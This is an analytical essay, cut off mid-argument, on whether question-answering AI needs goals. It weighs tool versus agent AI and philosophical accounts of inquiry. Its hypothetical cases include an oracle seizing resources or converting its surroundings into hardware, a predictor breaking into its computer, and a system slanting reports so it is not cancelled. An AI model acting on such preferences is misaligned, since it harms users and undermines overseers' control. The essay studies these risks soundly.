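# Inquiry as goal-directed activity, and whether hard questions need an agent to answer them

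## The question and the argument behind it

Inquiry is the activity of trying to settle a question by gathering evidence, reasoning, or both. For example, an agronomist might inquire into why the crop failed in half of a district's fields. She could look into the seed, the irrigation or some disease. Each of these would be a line of investigation, which is a connected series of steps (tests, searches, calculations) taken to answer the question or part of it. Many philosophers hold that nobody inquires without aiming to settle something. In AI safety, the field concerned with how advanced AI might do harm and how to prevent it, people have argued over a similar claim about machines since at least 2008. Some hope to build very capable systems that only answer questions and have no goals of their own. Others reply that a system would need goals to answer hard questions, because it would have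 to decide what to look into.

Suppose the district has forty fields and the crop failed in twenty. The agronomist's records list the seed batch, the canal and the harvest for each field. The farmers who lost their crop all sowed batch A and draw water from the east canal, while the others sowed batch B and draw from the west canal. A system that answers only from these records might still usefully report a 40 percent chance that the seed was bad, 40 percent that the water was, and 20 percent that the cause was a disease nobody wrote down. It cannot do much better, because bad seed and bad water would have left the same records.

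A different system decides which fields to sample next. It first requests soil from the failed fields nearest to and farthest from the canal's inlet, to check for salt left by bad water. Both readings are normal, so it drops the water hypothesis and requests roots from a failed field that borders a healthy one. The roots have lesions, so it requests leftover seed from batch A to find out whether a fungus came in with the seed. Each request depends on the result before it, so to fix the whole list in advance, someone would have to write down what to do after every possible result.

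### Tools, oracles and agents

A tool AI is a system that computes and displays answers or options and leaves every action to people. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that such tools will lose out to agents, traces the idea to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who proposed it in 2011 as a safer default for advanced AI. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one to a driver, who may ignore it. He said a tool and an agent differ in one instruction. Both use the data to calculate which action would score highest on some measure, but the tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. So a tool on this definition already ranks options. The agronomist could ask the records-only system which field would be most worth a visit, drive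 out, type in the result and ask again, and the system would still be a tool.

*Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". This definition limits what the system outputs but not how it works internally. A taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, summarised in LessWrong's *Oracle AI* entry, divides oracles into true AIs, which have "oracular goals", and systems without goals, such as predictors, which only give probabilities for answers. The taxonomy is a convenient way to sort proposals, but by excluding goalless systems from true AI, it settles by definition the question in dispute here.

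An agent, as the term is used here, is a system that chooses actions because of the results it expects from them. Other definitions are looser. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed systems, notes that no definition is widely accepted and uses four properties that a system can have to varying degrees: it can accomplish a goal without being told exactly how, its actions affect the world with little human mediation, it acts as if pursuing an objective, and it makes and carries out long plans. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent much more broadly, as a software system that includes at least one AI model and acts in an environment, where even fetching information from a website counts as an action. An AI program that looks up the weather is an agent under this broader definition, but would hardly count as one by the Index's four properties.

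Part of the trouble is that "agentic" covers two capacities, which the computer scientist Jie Wang (2026) separates in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*. Wang borrows the word "oracle" from the theory of computation, where it means a black box that a program can query. Wang's oracles may write to files or databases, so they need not be oracles in the safety sense. A stationary oracle draws its response to a given query from the same distribution on every call. An agentic oracle has at least one of two further capacities. It may control its own investigation by breaking a task into parts, posing queries to itself, evaluating partial results, revising its plan and deciding when to stop. Or it may have access to an environment, such as files, databases or the Web, which it can read and perhaps change. Neither capacity implies the other. For example, a program that downloads the latest soil readings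 from a set of fields, always in the same order, has access to an environment but doesn't control its investigation, while a theorem prover on a sealed computer can direct a long search without such access.

The two also carry different risks. Wang's paper emphasizes goal loss, its term for an action after which success is no longer reachable. If the crop system could order fieldwork directly, it might have the last standing failed field ploughed up to get at the roots, destroying the leaves that would have identified the disease. After a wrong answer from a stationary oracle, the user can usually just ask again. Wang shows that the probability of avoiding goal loss over a series of steps is the product of the probabilities of avoiding it at each one, so a 1 percent chance of goal loss per step leaves about a 37 percent chance of getting through a hundred steps. The danger comes from being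 able to change things, so a system with read-only access does not face it, however elaborately it plans its reading.

### Missing evidence and long working

The crop question is hard because the evidence is missing. The odds between two explanations, given the records, are

P(seed | records) / P(water | records) = [P(records | seed) / P(records | water)] × [P(seed) / P(water)].

Bad seed and bad water predict the agronomist's records equally well, so the likelihood ratio is one and the records do not change the odds between the two explanations. More computing power or a better model would not change the odds either. Someone has to collect new evidence that can distinguish the two.

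A theorem is hard to prove for another reason. The axioms and the statement already contain everything relevant to the answer, but working it out takes many steps. If a prover has ten plausible moves at each step and the proof takes thirty steps, there are 10^30 sequences to consider, too many to try. The prover has to choose which to pursue and which to drop, and it can do this without gathering information from outside.

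Roughly, then, access to an environment helps when evidence is missing, and control over one's own investigation helps when a question takes a long time to work out. The pairing is inexact, because gathering evidence can also require that control. An agronomist with access to every field still has to choose which to visit, since she has limited time before the farmers replant.

Wang's result about long tasks shows why claims about the advantages of "agentic" systems need to be precise. It concerns tasks with many stages, where the right move at each stage depends on everything that came before and there is no access to an environment. A program that consults a stationary oracle must send it the whole history every time, because the oracle retains nothing between calls. An agentic oracle with the same underlying knowledge can retain the history internally. With a hundred stages and a thousand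 new tokens (the word fragments that language models process) at each, Wang's formulas give 5.05 million input tokens for a perfect score with the stationary oracle and 100,000 with the agentic one. If rereading retained material is priced at a tenth of reading it fresh, the second figure rises to the equivalent of 595,000, and the advantage never exceeds tenfold however long the task. The proof relies only on the oracle's memory and does not require it to prefer one result to another.

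### The argument in steps

The case against goalless question-answerers takes several forms, and the following is a version that most of its proponents would probably recognise.

1. Hard questions cannot be answered in one pass, by a single run from question to answer.
2. Answering them takes many steps, with more lines of investigation open than anyone could follow, so something has to choose among them.
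3. Choosing well means choosing each step by how much it can be expected to contribute to the answer.
4. Choosing steps by their expected contribution to an end is pursuing that end, and an end that a system pursues is a goal.
5. So whatever answers hard questions has a goal.
6. Systems with goals bring certain risks, and confining a system to answers does not remove them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that the AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", since it has to plan which knowledge to acquire and pick an answer from all possible responses. He thought a goal of answering questions must then give rise to subgoals, such as finding efficient strategies, acquiring information and improving the system's own code. He did not insist on the word "goal", as long as people granted that a powerful process of selection had to be there. LessWrong's summary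 gives the extreme case of an oracle that converts everything outside its box into computing hardware because more computation would make its next answer more accurate.

A 2022 post, *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, applies the same reasoning to a system trained only to predict. Such a predictor already makes thousands of small decisions a second about which inputs to attend to, which computations to run first, and whether to continue a train of thought or stop and output a prediction. Training has shaped all of these decisions to make its predictions more accurate. If the predictor later gains a more drastic ability, such as breaking into the computer it runs on to get more resources, the post's default assumption is that it would use that ability for accuracy too, though the post concedes that this does not necessarily follow.

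The steps are not equally secure. Step 1, the claim that one pass is not enough, is plainly right for the crop question as long as the records are all there is to go on. For a theorem, it depends on how much a single pass can do, which is an empirical matter and changes as models improve. Step 2, the claim that something must choose, leaves open what does the choosing. It could be the model, the agronomist, or a scaffold, meaning ordinary program code around a model that decides when to call it, what to search for and when to stop. Wang proves that if one has the full description of an agentic oracle as a program that calls a stationary one, an outside program can reproduce its behaviour at the same quality and at no higher token cost. The control can then sit outside the oracle. Wang adds that assuming access to the full description is a strong assumption, and often unrealistic for commercial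 systems, whose workings are private.

AI researchers have argued mostly over step 4, the move from choosing well to having a goal. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Nate Soares argues that a system able to carry out long projects in a messy world will keep returning to its target whatever gets in the way, and he counts that behaviour alone as "wanting". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a system may be good at answering "which action would get the most X?" without wanting X. If it gives equally good advice when asked about Y instead, then whoever writes the question controls what it "wants", and the usual arguments about AI risk rely on people *not* having that control. He thought Soares's argument was persuasive mostly because it used "wanting" in two different senses.

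Participants in the exchange cited an earlier comment by Soares, who argued that reality is too large and chaotic for a full plan to exist in advance, so a plan for, say, a series of biology experiments has to contain the reasoner who will respond to the results. Another participant asked why one could not simply ask the system again whenever new information came in, as the agronomist does with her tool. Someone else thought that a system that could answer sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably have goals anyway, and that answering questions was unlikely to be the main one. Nobody in the exchange had a measurement that would decide between these positions.

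Getting from "has a goal" to the risks (step 6) takes a further premise about which goals training produces. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, uses evolution to show that a drive can help with a task for a long time without matching it. Natural selection favoured passing on genes and instilled a desire for hot meals, which served well enough until humans invented birth control. Against the predictor version, a commenter on the 2022 post objected that training would remove such drives while they were still clumsy, since a predictor that occasionally gave up accuracy to influence the world would score worse. The post's author replied that a system too weak to influence anything behaves just like an honest predictor, so training has nothing to correct until it is too late.

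### Four senses of "goal"

Much of this disagreement eases once we distinguish the meanings of "goal". The dispute involves at least four, and the crop investigation can illustrate each.

The weakest kind of goal is a success criterion, a standard by which others judge a system's output. The agronomist will count the answer as good if it names the real cause of the failure. Wang's framework contains a goal of this kind, a function that scores each output between zero and one. The system need not represent the standard, so the records-only system and even a thermometer have success criteria.

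Step ranking is choosing the next step by how much it is expected to help answer the question. If the seed and the water each have a 40 percent chance of being the cause, and disease has a 20 percent chance, a reliable test of the water should come before an equally reliable test for disease. Anything that makes this comparison is ranking steps, even if it has no memory of earlier comparisons and no stake in whether anyone runs the test.

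A held plan is a course of investigation that a system keeps and revises over many steps until it has settled the question. The crop system might decide to investigate the water first and the seed second, and to leave two failed fields untouched in case it needs them later. If the salt readings come back normal, it revises the order but still protects the two fields. If the plan were deleted halfway through, the system could not recover it from the latest reading alone.

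The strongest sense is a preference about outcomes beyond getting the question answered. A system with such a preference might find and report the fungus, then advise every farmer in the district to sow a single variety next year, because a uniform district would make the next failure easier to explain. It might also slant its report so that the agronomist keeps the project running. The 2022 post describes something similar when it defines a consequentialist as a system that pursues its objective like a maximiser of expected utility and does not rule out any means, including manipulating its users.

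Christiano's test helps to separate these. If the crop system is asked about a bridge collapse instead, its old ranking and plan should give way to new ones, while a preference about outcomes would remain and steer both investigations. A commenter on Soares's post made a similar point with chess. A program can plan many moves ahead to win, but it does nothing if its opponent tips over the board, because its planning covers only the game.

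Step 3 of the argument, if sound, establishes step ranking. The risks in step 6 mostly require a preference about outcomes, or at least a held plan that the system will defend against interference. The evidence has to show whether answering hard questions requires a system that ranks steps to have such a preference or plan as well. That evidence comes from philosophical argument, mathematics, experiments on people and machines, study of what goes on inside models, the record of research systems in use, and designs that try to do without goals. For each kind of evidence, the questions are which of the four senses it supports, and whether the goal in that sense has to be in the model, in the scaffold, or in the person who asked.

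## What philosophers say inquiry requires

Philosophers who hold that inquiry has an aim disagree about what the aim is and whether it is found in the inquirer's state of mind, in a plan she has made, or in the activity itself. They rely mostly on judgements about cases, such as whether a certain person counts as inquiring or is being irrational. These judgements can show what belongs to the concept of inquiry, but they bear less directly on machines, because a system might answer hard questions without inquiring.

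### Holding a question open

Jane Friedman (2019), in *Inquiry and Belief*, argues that anyone who inquires must have a goal-directed state of mind for as long as the inquiry lasts. Actions alone do not make an inquiry. A detective looking into a bank robbery might drive to a suspect's house and knock on the door, but someone visiting a friend does the same things. Friedman argues that even a long series of such actions would not be enough, because an actor preparing for a role could copy everything the detective does without caring who robbed the bank or trying to find out. She does not require bodily action, since that would rule out Descartes, who reasoned his way to his own existence from an armchair.

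Friedman gives two reasons to doubt that this state of mind is a desire to know. Very simple creatures inquire, and a desire about one's own knowledge may be too sophisticated for them. People also inquire into things they would rather not know, as when a detective works out how much money her partner stole. Friedman instead proposes attitudes directed at the question itself, such as curiosity, wondering and deliberating, which she calls interrogative attitudes. Getting the answer satisfies such an attitude, much as getting what one wants satisfies a desire.

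Friedman uses cases about Inspector Morse, the fictional Oxford detective, to support the norm that one ought not to inquire into a question while believing an answer to it. In the ordinary case, someone has shot a doctor, and Morse wonders who did it and tries to find out. In the second, Morse shot her himself, and he visits the scene, questions witnesses and takes notes as usual to avoid suspicion. In the third, an old enemy shot her and planted false memories and evidence that convince Morse he did it, so he pretends to investigate in the same way. Friedman finds it very hard to describe Morse as wondering who killed the doctor in either of the last two cases, where his investigation is only a pretense.

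Having an interrogative attitude seems insufficient for inquiring, though. Adam Pautz (2015), in *Comments on Jane Friedman, "Inquiry and Belief"*, replied to an early draft that treated the attitude as both necessary and sufficient. He imagined wondering for three seconds, during a department meeting, how much physical space the Internet takes up, and then turning back to the meeting. He thought he would not be inquiring in those three seconds, though he would be if he later looked it up. Friedman's published paper claims only that the attitude is necessary. Pautz also doubted the norm against inquiring into a question while believing an answer to it. In his example, a boy who believes in God because adults told him so can rationally read philosophers to become more sure while he keeps going to church.

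### Intending to answer it

Daniel Friedman (2024), in *Intentions and Inquiry*, replaces the questioning attitude with a question-directed intention, in which the inquirer intends to answer a question by coming to a settled attitude towards some answer. In a settled attitude, such as belief, knowledge or certainty, she takes herself to be entitled to rely on the answer. On his account, she is inquiring once she has acted on this intention, and for as long as she keeps it and it guides her.

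He supports this with a disenchanted scientist who feels no curiosity about the question her employer has given her but runs the experiments anyway, because she intends to answer it. It would be odd to deny that she is inquiring. A daydreamer, by contrast, wonders about the charges of subatomic particles but knows she will never do anything about it. Colleagues have good reason to distinguish her from a physicist who works on the topic, since only the physicist is likely to make progress and deserve their help. If wondering were enough for inquiry, a norm requiring inquirers to pursue their answers would make daydreamers irrational many times a day.

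Jane Friedman and Daniel Friedman disagree less about the scientist than it seems. Jane Friedman counts any state of trying to resolve a question as an interrogative attitude, with or without curiosity, so she could say that the scientist has one. Daniel Friedman stipulates that the scientist has none. Both think the scientist must be trying to answer the question, and Daniel Friedman adds an account of what trying involves over time.

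That account comes from Michael Bratman's theory of planning. Someone who intends an end is under rational pressure to work out the steps, to drop plans that conflict with it, and not to keep changing her mind. A physicist at lunch counts as inquiring because she is still disposed in these ways. The theory also explains what is wrong with the guilty Morse, who intends only to look as if he is investigating. If he came close to evidence that would convict him, he would hide it, whereas a genuine inquirer would collect it. This test relies on what someone would do in other circumstances, so it doesn't require access to anyone's mind, and one could try it on a machine.

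An intention of this kind has a built-in end, because it makes no sense to intend what one believes one has already achieved. For example, a president who has just taken the oath cannot sensibly intend to become president. So an inquirer who has reached the attitude she was after should stop. Cases of double-checking seem to be exceptions. A surgeon who knows that she has to remove the left kidney may still check the chart one last time to be absolutely sure. Daniel Friedman's explanation is that, with so much at stake, she forms a new intention to answer the same question with certainty. How long an inquiry should go on therefore depends partly on the standard the inquirer has set for settling the question.

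Process-based views combine the two accounts. They treat inquiry as a structured process in which questioning attitudes guide actions towards an epistemic goal, such as knowledge or understanding. The attitude starts the process and steers it as an intention steers an action, and the inquiry stops when the attitude does, whatever the person does next. On this view, someone who wonders but never looks anything up is not inquiring, and neither is someone who guesses the right answer. Defenders can stay neutral about which epistemic goal an inquirer must have.

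### What the activity aims at

Other philosophers hold that the aim belongs to the activity itself. In *Theory of Inquiry*, Kelp (2021) compares inquiry with chess, which has checkmate as its constitutive aim, meaning that it would not be chess without that aim. Going to a brainwashing service to have a belief installed is not inquiry, just as throwing the pieces around is not chess. Inquiry aims at settling a question, and Kelp argues that only knowledge settles one. Some of his rivals hold that true belief is enough, and others that justified belief is.

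His argument uses cases in which someone's justified belief is true only by luck. In one, there is a large prize for settling whether a mathematical conjecture is true. A careful mathematician submits a proof that several experts have approved, but a referee finds a subtle error in it. Later another mathematician submits a sound proof. The conjecture was true all along, so the first mathematician already had a justified true belief, yet the prize should go to the second. In another case, a client hires a detective to find out whether someone in his family murdered his wife. The client's uncle signs a convincing but false confession, and the detective believes it and leaves for the Caribbean. The killer was in fact a cousin, so the detective's answer, that it was someone in the family, is true and justified, but the client can still insist that he come back and finish the job.

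A third case concerns progress. A prison guard is looking into whether any inmate has drugs. He finds white powder in one cell and gets a confession, then discovers that the powder is harmless and the confession false. Another inmate does have drugs, so the guard's belief that someone did was true by luck. He has surely made progress by clearing his first suspect. But if his aim were only a true belief, he had already attained it before he cleared the suspect, and could not have moved closer to it. Similarly, in the crop failure from the last section, suppose a laboratory mixed up its samples and reported a fungus in the seed, and the seed happened to carry one. The agronomist would have the right answer but would still have work to do on the question.

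One rival to Kelp's view does without belief and knowledge. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, reports Beddor's proposal that inquiry aims to maximise epistemic value. A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and its epistemic value is, roughly, how good it is to have from the standpoint of getting at the truth. On the version Beddor favours, only a credence of 1 has the maximum value. Purely as an illustration, a credence *c* in the true answer can be scored as 1 − (1 − *c*)². If the seed was to blame, the system that gave that answer a 40 percent chance scores 0.64, and a system that reaches 90 percent after testing the roots and the leftover seed scores 0.99.

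This measure suits machines, which can output probabilities whether or not they have beliefs. But it also sets a stricter standard for finishing an inquiry. Someone seeking knowledge can finish with some doubt left, at least if knowledge does not require certainty. On Beddor's view, a credence of 0.99 still leaves room for improvement.

### The duty to take the means

Philosophers call norms about how to inquire "zetetic", from a Greek word for seeking. Jane Friedman gives the best-known one in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020). Her zetetic instrumental principle is that if one wants to figure out a question, one ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out. This is the ordinary rule that people should take the means to their ends, applied to questions.

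The instrumental principle conflicts with a standard view in epistemology because inquiry takes attention. Friedman imagines that she sells windows and needs to know how many the Chrysler Building has, so she stands outside Grand Central Station for an hour and counts. To get the count right, she has to ignore nearly everything else she could learn in that time, whether from the street around her or by drawing conclusions from what she already knows. On the standard view, however, people are always permitted to believe a claim for which they have excellent evidence, and to come to know anything they are in a position to know. If a bus goes by with an advertisement on its side, these norms permit her to read it and form a belief about what it is selling, but the instrumental principle forbids this if it would make her lose count.

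The person counting can obey all of these norms by continuing to count, since being permitted to believe something does not oblige her to believe it. Friedman objects that the norms conflict, because they make the same belief both permissible and impermissible. She takes the instrumental principle to be an epistemic norm, one that people follow when they get from ignorance to knowledge. If so, the epistemic norms for inquirers are inconsistent. She suggests a drastic remedy, rethinking the familiar norms of belief as norms of inquiry.

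Flamini, in *On instrumental zetetic normativity*, notes that the clash depends on the inquirer's limits. An ideal inquirer with unlimited time and mental capacity could form every belief her evidence supports without losing count of the windows. Real computers are limited too, though in different ways. A system with a camera and enough storage could film the whole street, count the windows first and form beliefs about the bus later, but it would still have to choose what to process before the answer was due.

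Several critics answer that the principle is practical, and that conflict between practical and epistemic demands is nothing new. Falbo compares inquiry with cooking and gardening. Someone who wants to cook a gourmet dinner has reason to go to the grocer's, but nobody concludes that a special "gastronomic" kind of norm governs shopping. Likewise, having an epistemic goal doesn't make the steps towards it matters of epistemology. Otherwise there would be an epistemic norm that hungry students should eat a sandwich, because they think better when fed. Kelp's view suggests the defence that inquiry always aims at an answer and so forms its own normative domain, whereas shopping only sometimes aims at dinner. Falbo replies that archery and Pokémon would then need their own domains too.

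Daniel Friedman also treats the principle as practical. He derives it from a general requirement on intentions: anyone who intends an end, and believes that some means is necessary and won't happen unless they intend it, must intend that means. Others disagree. Falbo, in *The Zetetic*, describes an argument by Flores and Woodard that there are epistemic norms on gathering evidence, as our criticism of people who gather it badly suggests. Claudia, for example, reads on a blog about fashionable diets that coconut oil in coffee is healthy, and believes it without looking further. People criticise her as an inquirer. Falbo suggests that they object to her unjustified belief, since the criticism would lose its point if she had suspended judgement.

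Thorstad, in *Inquiry and the epistemic*, thinks norms of inquiry and norms of belief are in real tension but don't contradict each other, because they evaluate different things. If Holmes watches a bird flying strangely outside the window while he is questioning a murder witness, he inquires badly, but the belief he forms about the bird may be perfectly rational. The same distinction applies outside epistemology. A passer-by who decides to save a drowning child because a coin landed heads has formed the right intention in a terrible way.

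Falbo doubts that we can separate the two kinds of evaluation so neatly. She imagines Enzo, a scientist so insecure that he can only do good research if he believes his colleagues adore him. They don't, and he has overwhelming evidence that they don't. Believing that they adore him would help him answer the questions he cares about, so the instrumental principle seems to favour a belief that the evidence rules out.

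### From the norm to the machine

The instrumental principle is similar to the claim that a system answering hard questions must choose its steps well, but it is weaker because it requires only the *necessary* means. In the crop case, the inquirer needs new evidence but no particular test, because examining either the roots or the leftover seed might be enough. An inquirer could satisfy the principle by picking among adequate tests at random. Jane Friedman says she is partial to a stronger norm that requires the best means, but she argues only from the weaker one. Ranking steps by their expected help would follow from the stronger norm but not the weaker one, so the case for ranking has to rest on the consequences of choosing badly, not on the concept of inquiry.

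The dispute over sandwiches also bears on Yudkowsky's claim about AI that a goal of answering questions produces subgoals, since almost anything can help an inquiry, including lunch and a false belief about one's popularity. Flamini gives two cases in which wanting an answer creates no duty to take the means to it. Someone who wants to know how to kill a business partner and hide the body has no duty to find out. Someone merely curious about a reserved partner's private life may be free to feel curious, but has no duty to break into her data, even if there is no other way to learn about it. Flamini instead proposes that a reason to find an answer provides a reason to take means to it, whose strength depends on the strength of the original reason. Other reasons can then outweigh it.

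In these cases, the inquirer holds back because she respects other people's lives and privacy as well as being interested in the question. A machine whose only aim was to answer questions would lack that restraint. This gives Yudkowsky's claim some support, but only for a system that considers every possible means to its answer. The crop system also takes means to an end, but it chooses only among soil, roots and seed, so it has no option to break into the farmers' bank accounts.

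Suppose the agronomist's employer plans to cancel the investigation tomorrow. Under the instrumental principle as Jane Friedman states it, the agronomist ought to take the necessary means to the answer as long as she wants it, and preventing the cancellation might be one of them. Friedman says she adopts this form mostly for ease of exposition, and that her examples involve inquirers with good reason to pursue their questions. She also mentions an alternative that requires one either to take the means or to give up the end. Daniel Friedman's requirement on intentions has this second form, so the agronomist would satisfy it just as fully by letting the question go. An intention to answer a question therefore does not by itself commit its holder to resisting interruption, even if it meets every rational requirement on intentions. This conclusion concerns what rationality demands, and is little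 guide to how a trained system would behave.

### Answering without inquiring

An almanac gives the time of sunset for every day of the year without inquiring into anything, though the astronomers who worked out the times did inquire. A correct answer therefore shows at most that someone inquired at some point, perhaps long before anyone asked. Many of the questions a language model can answer may be like this, because people had already settled them and written the answers down in the text it was trained on. But nobody has settled the question about the crop failure, so someone or something has to do so now.

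Whether a machine does the inquiring depends on what happens between the question and the answer. If Descartes could inquire from his chair, a machine doesn't need to be able to act on the world to inquire, so a theorem prover on a sealed computer might qualify. Daniel Friedman holds that we should understand intentions by their function, and that their content can be tacit. On that view, the crop system comes quite close to having an intention directed at a question, because it keeps to one question, revises its plan as results come in, and stops when it has an answer. Some philosophers will say that a real intention takes more than this, perhaps consciousness. They may be right, but the risks in the argument about AI come from what a system does, whether or not we say it has intentions.

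Not everything that takes part in an inquiry has to share its aim. The agronomist's salt meter contributes readings but has no aim. Suppose she also hires an assistant to count and record the lesions on each root. He has to remember which roots he has done, and he is trying to get the count right. In that sense he has a small inquiry of his own, into how many lesions there are, but he may not care why the crop failed or even know that anyone is asking.

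Kelp allows for such participants in a footnote. Someone can play chess while trying to lose, so engaging in an activity cannot require adopting its aim. Falbo describes Kelp's position more strictly. On her account of it, a detective who examines bloodstains with a magnifying glass but isn't trying to find out who committed the crime is not inquiring. Jane Friedman's treatment of the guilty Morse suggests how to reconcile the two. Morse isn't inquiring into the murder, but the Thames Valley Police are, and he may be taking part in their inquiry. She allows that a police force can be an inquirer. The group, or the person who directs the work, can then have the aim while some participants lack it. A language model that a scaffold calls for one subtask after another could be such a participant.

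On any of these accounts, an agronomist who consults a tool but visits the fields herself is the inquirer, because she keeps the question open and carries the plan from one visit to the next. If she hands the whole investigation to a machine and waits for the result, the accounts imply that something else must fill that role for there to be an inquiry. They don't determine whether that is the model or the scaffold around it.

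Intending to settle a question is also different from having a preference about how things turn out. The disenchanted scientist has no stake in her question, and would presumably work on a new one if her employer assigned it next month. The detective investigating her partner would prefer never to learn the answer, but she inquires anyway.

The scientist presumably wants to keep her job, and the detective may care about justice or her own reputation, so these cases do not show an intention with no preferences behind it. People who accept an assigned question pursue it because they want something else. Cases about people can't settle whether a machine could take up a question without any such preferences.

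Whether an inquiry can end also depends on the standard for settling the question. A system that stops at knowledge, or at some agreed level of confidence, can finish, but one that must reach complete certainty or keep raising its credence always has a reason to run another test. In LessWrong's example, an oracle with this kind of endless inquiry turns everything around it into computing hardware. The danger comes from combining a standard that nothing satisfies with an unrestricted choice of means, and inquiry requires neither.

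Among the four senses of "goal", Kelp's constitutive aim is a success criterion. It belongs to the activity, and one can judge the result by it whatever the participants want. Jane Friedman's interrogative attitude requires more, because the inquirer has to keep the question open for as long as the inquiry lasts, but the inquirer need not have ranked any steps. Daniel Friedman's question-directed intention is a plan, however sketchy, held by whoever conducts the inquiry, whether that is a person, a group or perhaps a machine that does the whole job. The stronger norm about choosing the best means adds the requirement to rank steps. None of these accounts requires an inquirer to have a preference about outcomes beyond getting the question answered.

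## The argument that question-answering systems do better as agents

The philosophers' accounts concern what counts as inquiry, and a machine that doesn't inquire in their sense could still give excellent answers. People who doubt that tool AI will last argue instead about performance. They say that a system that only answers questions will be slower than one that can act and, on a stronger version of the argument, less intelligent too. Some add that a system good enough at pursuing answers will end up pursuing other goals as well.

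### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky set out his full proposal in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with dangerous AI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. He wrote that Google Maps has no reason to trick a driver because it isn't trying to maximise anything. He suspected that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. If so, programmers could always build a tool by leaving out the step that carries out the action.

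Karnofsky also answered the objection that a system may need new data to score options well, and that collecting data is an action. He replied that a tool takes its data as fixed and, when more would help, displays what to collect and why. People could later let it skip their review for kinds of requests that had proved safe. The agronomist, for example, might approve every soil test for a season and then let the system order soil tests itself, while still deciding about anything that damages a field.

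In his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky argued that most of the difficulty remains when an AI plans but does not carry out its plans. Karnofsky's outline of such a system relied on four parts that nobody knew how to build: one to work out what the user wants, one to predict consequences, one to find good plans among too many to check, and one to explain the result. An agent would also need the first three.

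Yudkowsky thought the fourth was dangerous in itself. The full explanation of a chess computer's move is a tree of billions of possible continuations, so something has to decide which part to show the player. If the system picks the explanation that will make the user's beliefs most accurate, it is choosing its words by their effect on a person. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

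This argument does lead to a preference about outcomes, but only for a system that chooses its words by their expected effect on the reader. It does not apply to a map that draws every route the same way. However, a fixed display may be useless for a hard question. Yudkowsky's example was a DNA sequence that supposedly codes for a protein that cures cancer, where people could not check for themselves how the protein would fold. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether people can check answers they did not work out. This varies by question, and the agronomist can check hers by looking for the fungus.

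Karnofsky had also claimed that software naturally takes the form of tools. Yudkowsky answered that a computer reallocates memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix without human approval. He argued that programmers design software to consult people only when the advice is worth the delay, which it usually isn't.

### Why users would choose agents

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, developed that last point in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He started from Amdahl's law, which limits how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the total time, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the whole by a factor of at most 1/*h*. If a supervisor causes half the delay in a trading system, improving the program can at most double the system's speed. As the program improves, its owner gains more by replacing the supervisor,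 even if the replacement is worse in some respects.

People also make mistakes, as they did in "advanced chess", where players have a computer to help them. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders, but later the players mostly picked among moves the machine suggested. By around 2007, Gwern says, human errors increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a mouse slip. He concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but he expects the pressure to persist.

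The strength of the economic pressure to remove the human depends on how much of the total time her decisions take. Suppose each test in the crop investigation takes a week and the agronomist needs an hour to read the result and choose the next test. Removing her would save less than 1 percent of the time. A theorem prover that takes thousands of steps a second would be far slower if it had to ask someone at each one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI might develop beyond human level, notes that an AI may propose scientific hypotheses at digital speed, but confirming them still takes as long as the chemistry or biology takes. The economic argument is thus strongest for questions that need long reasoning. It is weakest for those that wait on evidence, unless one agronomist has to supervise hundreds of investigations at once.

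Whatever replaces the person has to rank the possible tests and keep a plan from one week to the next, as she did. The argument therefore suggests that a system needs to rank steps and sometimes keep a plan. A scaffold could do both, and saving time doesn't require the system to have any preference beyond getting the answer.

### Why agents might also be more intelligent

Gwern's second argument, which would apply even if people had unlimited time, is that a system learns and infers better when it can choose what to compute and what to learn from. He finds such choices at several levels.

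Some of the choices a question-answering system can make are internal to a single computation. A neural network with an attention mechanism gives more weight to the parts of its input that matter most for the output. Other networks choose how long to compute before answering. During training, an algorithm can choose which examples to use next and how far to adjust the network after each one. In active learning, the learner requests the data expected to be most informative, which on some toy problems cuts the number of examples it needs from roughly 1/*ε* to roughly log(1/*ε*), where *ε* is the tolerated error. Beyond training a single network, programs can search for better network designs, and systems can run experiments on the world.

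He gives two reasons why choosing helps so much. Most data points are predictable, so a model learns almost nothing from another thousand of them, but it may learn a great deal from one in an unexplored region. Some successes also require long sequences of actions that would almost never occur by chance. A dataset of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that learned only from it could not learn to grip. A system that tries its best movement, sees what happens and tries a variation can gradually learn to do so.

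Data from human experts has another kind of gap, because experts avoid terrible moves and so their records don't show how to respond to them. Programs that learned Go only from human games could have serious trouble with a "ladder", a chase across the board that a competent player would never pursue if it was bound to fail. Programs that play against themselves run into such positions and learn from them.

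One of Gwern's examples suggests that a chooser can be very simple. If each customer joins one of *n* queues at random, the longest expected wait grows roughly as log *n* / log log *n*. If each looks at two random queues and joins the shorter one, it grows only as log log *n*. Looking at three or more adds little, and a two-line program could make the choice.

### Testing the proof

Gwern supports the general claim with what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can do everything a tool can do, since it can simply decline to act. Where actions don't help, it matches the tool, and where they do help, it can beat it. In symbols, let *T* be the set of ways a tool could behave, *A* the set of ways an agent could behave, and *V* a measure of how good the results are. Since *A* contains *T*,

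max *V* over *A* ≥ max *V* over *T*.

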